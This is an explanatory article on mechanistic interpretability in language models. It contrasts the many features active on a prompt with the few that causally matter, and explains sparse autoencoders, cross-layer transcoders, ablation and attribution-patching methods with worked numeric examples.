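# Active features and causally important features in language models: why only a small share matter for a given prompt

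## What is an active feature, and when does it matter to an output?

A large language model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to predict what comes after a piece of text, called the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. One common approach breaks them down into "features", learned components that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as a person's name. Thousands of features can be active on a single short prompt. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* that a small, well-chosen subset of the active features reproduces a model's output about as well as a random subset many times larger. They called this difference the causal sparsity gap.

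### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve layers and uses lists of 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to each token's list, so the list is always the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it.

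A layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens: each of its "heads" weighs the current and earlier tokens and copies something from them to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It spreads the residual stream over a wider row of units called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and combines the results into a list of the original length. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as equations, which in words come to:

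stream after attention = incoming stream + sum of the attention heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the token "Mary" should get a high logit and "John" a lower one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

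### Features in place of neurons

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. If that is right, the better unit to study is a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons or across the residual stream. Nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so researchers train a second, simpler network to find them.

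The standard network for this job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream entering layer 8, and must rebuild them from a few features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector. The response is called the feature's activation, and the network sets it to zero if it would be negative. The SAE then multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activations, which drives most of them to zero on any given token.

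Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior can be explained with fewer SAE features than neurons. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small research model, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This advantage is disputed, and the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) states the opposite view.

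A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder feature therefore stands in for part of a computation, while an SAE feature describes a state of the model. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

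The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes a step further. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for every destination. For layer ℓ the sum runs over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ (activation of feature × its decoder vector for layer ℓ)

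Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it greatly simplifies the chains of features that lead from prompt to output. It also lets them build a replacement model: the original model with every MLP's output swapped for the CLT's reconstruction, and with the attention layers left in place. The swap has a cost, since reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top next token agreed with the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. (They had left out the easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.)

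To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *local* replacement model, which adds the missing error back in and holds the attention patterns fixed. Its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's, but they warn that the two models may still produce that output through different mechanisms. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues, who used existing public CLTs for two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They make their claims conditional on the quality of those CLTs.

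### Active features and causal contribution

A feature is active at a token if its activation there is above zero, and active on a prompt if it is active at one or more of the prompt's tokens. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses the same test. The test doesn't account for strength, so an activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 30.

Counts also depend on whether they include repeats. A feature occurrence is one feature active at one token position. If a feature for the name John is active on both Johns in the sentence about Mary, it counts as one active feature but two occurrences. Chen and colleagues set their budgets in occurrences, but the work of writing explanations depends on the number of distinct features, because each needs explaining only once.

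Whether a feature is active depends on the input it receives. Testing whether it matters to the output requires an intervention, which means changing the feature's activation, running the rest of the model, and comparing the new output with the old. The feature's causal contribution is the size of the resulting change on a chosen measure. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues formally define it as the average change in the measure when a component's activation is replaced with its value on a different prompt. A simpler intervention sets the activation to zero, which for an SAE feature means subtracting the activation times the decoder vector from the residual stream.

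An invented example shows how far activity and contribution can come apart. Suppose the residual stream at the final position holds just three numbers, and the vocabulary has just three tokens: "Mary", "John" and "the". The logit of "Mary" equals the first number, the logit of "John" equals the second, and "the" always has a logit of 1. Nothing reads the third number. Two features write to this stream:

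- Feature A has an activation of 9 and a decoder vector of (0, 0, 1), so it adds (0, 0, 9).
- Feature B has an activation of 0.5 and a decoder vector of (2, 0, 0), so it adds (1, 0, 0).

The rest of the model supplies (2, 2, 0), so the total is (3, 2, 9). The logits are 3 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1 for "the", which gives "Mary" a probability of 67%. Removing feature A changes the stream to (3, 2, 0) but leaves all the logits unchanged. Removing only feature B, whose activation is one-eighteenth of A's, lowers "Mary" to a tie with "John" at 42% each.

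Effects of exactly zero should be rarer in real models than in the example, because real models read every slot at least a little and normalise the residual stream before computing logits. A feature's effect on the output still depends on its activation, the direction it writes in, and how strongly the rest of the model responds to that direction on the given prompt.

### How to measure a change in the output

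The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". In the example it starts at 1, so "Mary" is *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as "John". The measure is easy to read and bears directly on the task, but it doesn't cover any other tokens.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole list of probabilities before and after. If P stands for the original probabilities and Q for the altered ones, then

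KL = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Logit difference lacks this property. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, part of a model can have a larger logit difference than the whole as well as a smaller one. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel in an average, which cannot happen with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues measure KL at the last token of the prompt, between the original model and a replacement model restricted to the features they keep.

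The two measures can give different results for the same feature. Suppose part of the contribution from "the rest of the model" above came from a feature C, with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of (1, 1, 0). It raises both names equally, as a feature for "a name comes next" might.

| Intervention | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
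| None | 3, 2, 1 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| Remove A (activation 9) | 3, 2, 1 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B (activation 0.5) | 2, 2, 1 | 42% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Remove C (activation 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 58% | 1 | 0.05 |

By logit difference, feature C is as irrelevant as feature A. By KL divergence it has a little under half the effect of B.

Faithfulness puts a kept set of features on a scale between a ruined model and the intact one. Chen and colleagues use the formula

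Faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

Here L(M) is the logit difference of the full model, L(C) is the difference with only the set C kept, and L(∅) is the difference for a fully corrupted baseline. Corruption here means running the model on a similar prompt that lacks the information needed for the right answer. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the baseline −1 and the kept set 1.5, the faithfulness is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. A score of 1 means the kept set recovers the full model's logit difference in favor of the right answer, although the probabilities of other tokens may still differ from the full model's.

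Scores under this name are not always comparable. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the same formula but use a different zero point, a model in which every component takes its average value. Wang and colleagues subtract no baseline. Their selected attention heads fall 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which they report as 87% of the full performance.

### The two test tasks

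The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Every prompt names two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model should complete the sentence with the other name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 (odds of about 35 to 1). They also measured faithfulness against this mean difference. To create corrupted prompts, they put three unrelated names into the same templates, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 IOI-type prompts.

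Doc-String, the other task, comes from computer code. A Python function lists its arguments in its first line, and the documentation underneath often repeats them in the same order, one per line, each after the marker ":param". Given a function `resize(image, width, height)` and documentation that has already covered `image` and `width`, the next argument after ":param" should be `height`. As in IOI, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to pick it from several candidates. Unlike in IOI, the order of the candidates determines the answer.

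The IOI task also provides a real example of a feature that is strongly active but seems to do little. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared all 24,576 features of a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small across 300 prompts, looking for features that separate the model's failures on the task from its successes. The feature that separated them best was labeled "cryptographic keys". Its average activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones, a ratio of about 56.

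The reason was a homonym. In some of the sentences, the object that changes hands is "the keys", and the feature responded to that phrase. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained the phrase. To test whether a feature for the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the choice of name, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi zeroed the feature at every token position of those prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two, when it should have risen if the feature were causing the failures.

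This rules out little beyond the simplest explanation. Accuracy changes only when the model's written answer changes, so the logits may have shifted without affecting it. The paper also leaves open the possibility that several features carry the effect jointly, or that the damage happens in an earlier layer.

How often a feature fires, like how strongly it fires, is an unreliable guide to whether it matters to an output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* compared features' firing frequency with their causal importance across 20 SAEs of four designs. In three designs, features that fired less often were more likely to matter (correlations between −0.70 and −0.10). In the fourth, TopK, the correlation was strongly positive (+0.74), which the paper attributes to how TopK selects its active features.

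### The causal sparsity gap

The causal sparsity gap is the difference between the number of features active on a prompt and the much smaller number needed to reproduce the output to a given fidelity. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term, picked 100 feature occurrences by estimated causal contribution and measured the KL divergence. A random draw from the active set needed around 4,000 occurrences to do as well.

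Under this definition, the number of features that matter depends on the chosen fidelity. In the three-feature example, feature B alone is enough if a KL divergence of 0.06 is acceptable, but an exact match requires both B and C. All three features are active in both cases, so the gap between the number of active features and the number that matter shrinks as the required fidelity rises.

Whether a feature matters depends partly on the prompt. A feature for cryptographic keys may not matter in a sentence about Mary and John but may be essential in a manual on encryption.

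Whether a feature matters can also depend on how the output is measured. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single vocabulary item and measured how deleting one changes that item's logit. The logit fell in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested, so these features usually matter by a measure closely tied to what they respond to. But with one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the token's rank among all candidates nearly always recovered to within a factor of two of its rank before the deletion.

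Even the intact model's success rate depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked "Mary" above "John", and got 99.3%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model to write the right name next, and got 79.7% for GPT-2 small. The two studies also used different sentences, but the stricter scoring probably explains part of the difference.

The choice of intervention also affects the result, though this is easier to overlook. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. When they re-tested the IOI heads of Wang and colleagues under several equally reasonable methods, the scores ranged from below zero to above 100%, compared with the original 87%.

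They also give an example where the right answer is known, a tiny hand-built transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. If a researcher replaces the signal on that connection with its value from another input, nothing changes, so the connection looks superfluous. If the researcher replaces it with zeros, the position information is lost and the model fails. Both results are correct, but they measure different things because the first test keeps the position information and the second removes it.

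Removing a component can also understate what it normally does. Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and disabled them all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not usually copy the name did so instead.

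## How many features are active on a single prompt?

Chen and colleagues counted an average of 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B, across all layers and tokens. The dictionaries, meaning the full sets of learned features, are much larger. The CLT for Llama has 524,288 features (32,768 in each of 16 layers), and the one for Gemma has 425,984 (16,384 in each of 26 layers). The number of occurrences equals 0.8% of the dictionary size for Llama and 1.2% for Gemma.

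These percentages are upper limits on the share of the dictionary that is active, because a feature active at several tokens is counted several times. One IOI prompt, "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", is about 15 tokens long if each word and comma is one token. If that length is typical, an average of about 280 features are active per token in Llama and 350 in Gemma. (The Doc-String prompts are longer, so if the averages include them, the true figures per token are lower.) The number of distinct active features in the Llama prompt would then be between about 280, or 0.05% of the dictionary, if the same features were active at all 15 tokens, and 4,188 if each feature were active at just one.

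Features recur a great deal across similar prompts. Chen and colleagues kept 100 occurrences on each of 2,000 prompts, but these 200,000 occurrences came from only about 4,400 distinct features in Llama and 4,000 in Gemma. Much of that reuse must be between prompts, since the prompts share templates. The paper also estimates the cost of explaining everything active on one prompt by multiplying a price per feature by 4,188. This estimate is too high to the extent that features repeat within the prompt.

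### Counts per token

Most studies report L0, the average number of features active per token, rather than a total for the prompt. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported an L0 of 88 for their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the 18-layer test model and 235 for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both counts include all layers. The two dictionaries hold 10 million and 30 million features respectively, so on average fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at each token.

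The Haiku dictionary is 57 times the size of the Llama one but has a similar number of features active per token, and probably fewer. A very small active share may therefore show only that the dictionary is very large. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dictionaries, lists another CLT for Gemma-2-2B with about 98,000 features at layer 6, six times as many as in the CLT that Chen and colleagues used for the same model. If the same number of features were active, the active share at that layer would be a sixth as large.

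Counts from SAEs usually cover a single layer. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE, a method for finding the features that most influence an answer. They tested it on question-answering prompts, each with a passage of about 120 words. An SAE with 131,000 features, at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, had an average of 103 active features "per example". This is probably the count for the last token, not the whole prompt, because they use the last token to define half of the active set and say that half has about 51 features. A second SAE, at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, had about 52 of its 65,536 features active per token.

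SAEs at successive layers of the residual stream capture much of the same information, so multiplying 103 by the number of layers would count that information repeatedly. A single CLT feature can cover a contribution to many layers, so the product isn't comparable with a CLT's total.

Transcoders trained separately for each layer also tend to represent a repeated step several times, which raises the count of active features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represented the whole chain with features in layer 1. Training for few active features may encourage such shortcuts. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week research project, argues that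 common sparsity penalties can push CLTs to skip intermediate steps that the original model carries out. The lower count would then make the picture of the computation less accurate.

The counts also omit anything the dictionary fails to capture. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% on a normalised scale, and the one for Haiku had 21.7%. The error can be much larger on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost everything they could trace at the scrambled tokens was reconstruction error rather than features.

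### How the total grows with the prompt

The expected total for a prompt is a simple product:

active occurrences = L0 × number of tokens

At an L0 of 88, a 15-token prompt has 88 × 15 = 1,320 active occurrences and a 1,000-token prompt has 88,000. The table applies the same calculation to the other dictionaries, assuming the average per token stays the same in longer text. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the 15-token column gives the measured averages, and the other figures depend on the estimated prompt length.

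| Dictionary | Features in dictionary | Layers counted | Active per token | 15 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 18-layer model | 10 million | all | 88 | 1,320 | 88,000 |
| CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | all | 235 | 3,525 | 235,000 |
| CLT, Llama-3.2-1B | 524,288 | all | about 280 | 4,188 | about 280,000 |
| CLT, Gemma-2-2B | 425,984 | all | about 350 | 5,190 | about 350,000 |
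| SAE, Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 131,000 | one | about 103 | about 1,550 | about 103,000 |

The number of distinct active features grows more slowly than the number of occurrences, since a longer text activates many of the same features again, and it can't exceed the size of the dictionary. But at 280 occurrences per token, a prompt of about 1,900 tokens would have more active occurrences than the Llama CLT has features. Dividing occurrences by total features would then give an "active share" of over 100%, so the 0.8% figure makes sense only for short prompts.

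The number of connections between features grows even faster. The 1,320 occurrences in the 15-token example form about 870,000 pairs, and doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples that number. Only some pairs can be connected, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones and never from later tokens to earlier ones. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues write that the connections in their graphs can number in the millions on short prompts.

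Long prompts have also been an obstacle for public tools. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced the release of open CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The post also introduced graphs for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, but with prompts limited to 64 tokens until the software used less memory.

### The count is partly a training choice

The people who train a dictionary have a large say in how many features will be active. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 "in the low hundreds" because early trials at that level gave results they could interpret. They controlled it through a penalty that training adds to the reconstruction error:

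penalty = λ × Σ tanh(c × size of the feature's decoder vectors × activation)

The sum runs over all features, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1. An inactive feature therefore adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ, so the total is roughly λ times the number of strongly active features. Training tends to keep such a feature active only where this reduces the reconstruction error by more than about λ, so raising λ lowers the number of strongly active features. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the penalty as they made the dictionaries larger, because L0 otherwise went up.

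The TopK rule sets the number more directly. The person training the dictionary picks k, and the rule keeps the k highest-scoring features at each token. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues describe several versions in a 2025 review of circuit research. In a CLT, the rule can pick the top k in every layer or the top k across all layers together. The choice matters because, when the number is not fixed for each layer, it generally rises through the model and drops sharply in the last few layers. Another version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Neuronpedia lists a set of BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

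Two dictionaries for the same model can therefore give very different counts. One of the single-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia has an average L0 of 76 at layer 0 alone. The CLT that Chen and colleagues used for this model has an estimated 350 active features per token across 26 layers, or about 13 per layer. Totals for one dictionary don't carry over to another, and certainly not to dictionaries for newer models, such as the SAEs, transcoders and CLTs for Gemma 3 in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

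Some of the surplus of active features is deliberate. Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of getting a small graph: training a very sparse dictionary, or training a less sparse one and then discarding the least influential features. A mix of the two preserved most of the model's computation. They advise training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times higher than the number of features per token wanted after pruning.

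### What a larger active budget does

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three values of k (32, 64 and 128). They call k the active budget. It is only a maximum, because the SAE sets negative scores to zero after picking the top k, and at high k the lowest-ranked picks are often negative.

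They then tested whether features stay active when a text is reworded. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that, if it is active on a text, it is also active on a paraphrase. They focused mainly on rare features, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Active budget k | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Raising the budget k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, reducing the error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89, but it also lowered the average sensitivity of rare features by almost 15 percentage points. Dictionary size made little difference to average sensitivity (0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from smallest to largest). However, the smaller dictionaries probably lost more sensitivity as k rose, since the largest had a sensitivity of 0.585 at k = 128 in the study's main experiment, well above the 0.497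 average for that budget.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to features having nearly equal scores around the cutoff. The scores just above and just below the cutoff were within 0.01 of each other on 10% of inputs with k = 32 and on 54% with k = 128. A slight change in wording can then push a feature out of the active set. One rare feature ranked last of the 128 active features on the original sentence, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th on the paraphrase. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

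The test is a limited guide to ordinary prompts. Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on one averaged activation per text, not token by token. They also point out that a rare feature may respond to a particular wording, in which case it should switch off when the wording changes. They varied k separately from dictionary size only in GPT-2. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they raised both together, and sensitivity fell from 0.987 to 0.929, a much smaller loss. They did not test whether the features that dropped out had mattered to the model's output.

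An extra training term repaired part of the damage without lowering k. It keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase, and it raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts. The reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Two dictionaries with the same k and almost the same reconstruction error can thus differ in which features stay active when a prompt is reworded.

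## How is a feature's causal contribution measured?

Measuring causal contribution by direct intervention takes one run of the model per feature per prompt. Llama-3.2-1B averages 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt, so testing all of them on the 2,000 IOI prompts that Chen and colleagues used would take about 8.4 million runs. Faster methods estimate the effects of all features at once from gradients, which are the rates at which the output measure changes as each internal value changes. Researchers then have to check these estimates against direct interventions.

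### Changing one feature at a time

To ablate a feature, a researcher has to put some other value in place of its activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, usually a corrupted version of the prompt.

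Two rarer methods are optimal ablation, which replaces the feature's activation with the constant that harms the model's predictions least, and Gaussian noising, which adds random noise to the model's input.

Zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a model, since nothing in training makes it neutral. It is a more natural choice for SAE and transcoder features, which are zero on most tokens. But setting hundreds of features to zero together may produce a residual stream unlike any the model normally processes. The model's output may then change partly because the residual stream is unusual and partly because the features are missing.

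A feature's measured effect depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose feature C from the earlier three-token example, which raises "Mary" and "John" equally, responds whenever a name should come next and has an activation of 1 on every IOI prompt. Zero ablation gives a KL divergence of 0.05. Mean ablation over IOI prompts replaces 1 with 1 and has no effect, but if the mean is taken over general text and is 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.04. Resample ablation also has no effect, because the corrupted prompt calls for a name too. Zero ablation measures the feature's whole contribution, including the part that is the same on both prompts, which resample ablation leaves out.

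Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. A feature's patching effect is exactly zero if its activation is the same on both prompts. This is always true at tokens before the prompts first differ, because information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues patched CLT features one at a time and found that, on average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect on the output. They attribute the other features' lack of effect to redundancy, with other features making up for the missing one. Some features may also have no effect because their activations are equal on both prompts. This method gives most features the same score of zero, so it can't rank them.

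### Necessary and sufficient features

Patching can go in either direction. Copying a feature's corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the feature is necessary, meaning that the model is less likely to give the right answer without it. To test whether the feature is sufficient to restore the right answer, its clean value is copied into the corrupted run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports both directions, as well as zero ablation when no contrasting prompt is available.

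A feature can be sufficient to change a model's answer without being necessary for the original answer. Suppose a model answers "Mary" if a score is positive and "John" if it is negative, and two features each contribute −0.5 to the score on prompt 1 and +1 on prompt 2. On prompt 1 the score is −1, so the model answers "John". Removing either feature leaves a score of −0.5 and the same answer, so neither feature is necessary. But copying either feature's value from prompt 2 raises the score to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and changes the answer to "Mary", so either feature is sufficient.

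*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised model. The effect of removing a component depends on its contribution on the current prompt, whereas the effect of patching it depends on the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

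### Removing a cross-layer feature

The effects of CLT features are also harder to measure because each feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting a feature's decoder vector at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. If the original model's MLP output at layer 3 depends partly on its MLP output at layer 2, removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 already changes the output at layer 3, and a second subtraction there removes too much.

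Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once, before the run, and holding the MLPs to those values up to a chosen layer. Later layers run without this constraint. Fixing the outputs also overwrites any knock-on effects inside the fixed range, so the measured effect depends on where the range ends, and no single choice captures the whole effect of a feature.

### Attribution patching

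Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) × gradient

Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the other, and the logit difference rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of the patch is (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4. This is called a first-order estimate because it treats the output as a straight-line function of the activation.

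The number of passes falls because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained, gives the gradient for every component. Each pair of prompts needs two ordinary forward passes and one backward pass, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note, so 2,000 pairs need 6,000 passes instead of 8.4 million.

The choice of output measure also affects gradient-based estimates. KL divergence from the original output is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and the estimate would give every feature a score of zero. Researchers who use KL divergence therefore have to take the gradient somewhere else, for example on the corrupted prompt.

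The straight-line assumption fails most clearly in attention. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, so a token with a very low score gets almost no weight, and small changes to its score barely change that weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only after the score has risen by about ln(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. If a patch raises that score by 5, the true weight rises from 1% to 60%, while a gradient-based estimate gives only 6%.

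Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where such errors come from. For a single activation, their main result comes to

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

where the curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The square means that doubling the size of a patch roughly quadruples the error. Most of the curvature came from the later parts of the network, not from the component being patched. It was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse.

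One example is an attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated names, an important step in the IOI task. The head ranked 7th of 144 by its true patching effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which placed the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by this estimate would have discarded it.

To measure the error more generally, Zhang and Wang averaged it over the five components with the largest true effects and divided by the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error was 18% for GPT-2 and 17% for Gemma-2-2B on IOI, but 52% for Gemma-2-2B on factual questions. Their correction estimates the curvature with further backward passes and moves towards the new activation in several steps. With five steps, the errors fell to 3%, 7% and 41%. The correction needs separate passes for each component, so they recommend using it only where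 attribution patching's estimate looks unreliable.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the remaining estimates, as in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). This can work because the errors are systematic. In GPT-2, the estimate of a component's effect tended to be wrong in the same way from one set of prompts to another.

### The Feature Attribution Patching score

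Feature Attribution Patching (FAP) is the version that Chen and colleagues developed for CLT features. Since a CLT feature writes to several places, or sites, in the residual stream, FAP estimates its effect at each site and adds the estimates up. For feature *f* at token position *t*,

FAP score(*f*, *t*) = Σ (Δa × W) · g

where the sum runs over the sites. The three quantities are:

- Δa, the feature's activation on the clean prompt minus its activation on the corrupted prompt, both at position *t*
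- W, the vector that the feature writes to the site for each unit of activation
- g, the gradient of the output measure with respect to the residual stream at that site

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results.

Take a residual stream with two entries and a feature X that writes to two sites. Its activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so Δa = 2. Suppose the write vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, −1), and the gradients of the logit difference are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1). Then

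site 1: 2 × (1, 0) · (0.2, 0.3) = 0.4

site 2: 2 × (0.5, −1) · (0.4, 0.1) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

The score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which predicts that giving X its corrupted activation would lower the logit difference by about 0.6. The table adds two more invented features at the same sites. Feature Y is very strongly active on both prompts, and feature Z has write vectors of (0, −1) and (−1, −1).

| Feature | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Δa | Site 1 | Site 2 | FAP score |
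|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Feature Z lowers the logit difference but ranks above X because Chen and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of the score before keeping the top K. This fits their aim of reproducing the model's output, including whatever pulls it away from the right answer.

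Feature Y scores zero whatever its output, because its activation is the same on both prompts. How much dropping Y harms the model depends on what replaces its activation. If dropped features are given their activations from the corrupted prompt, nothing changes, but if they are set to zero, the model loses an activation of 30.

### Relevance patching

In relevance patching (RelP), Rezaei Jafari and colleagues multiply the activation difference from attribution patching by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. This older technique passes credit back from the output through the network, layer by layer, with rules meant to keep the total credit the same.

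In a transformer, many of the rules treat the non-linear part of a step as a fixed number. For example, normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds that divisor at its value on the original prompt. Where a layer multiplies two signals, each gets half the credit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes the result as an ordinary gradient through a linear stand-in for the model. That paper also holds the attention weights fixed, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not do in their experiments.

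The activation function SiLU, which many MLPs use, shows why this can help. SiLU multiplies its input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. At *x* = −1.28, the factor is 0.218 and the output is −0.28, the function's minimum. The gradient there is zero, so attribution patching predicts that setting the input to zero won't change the output, but the output rises by 0.28. RelP holds the factor at 0.218 and correctly predicts a rise of 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28. Its prediction is exact when the input is set to zero and approximate for other values.

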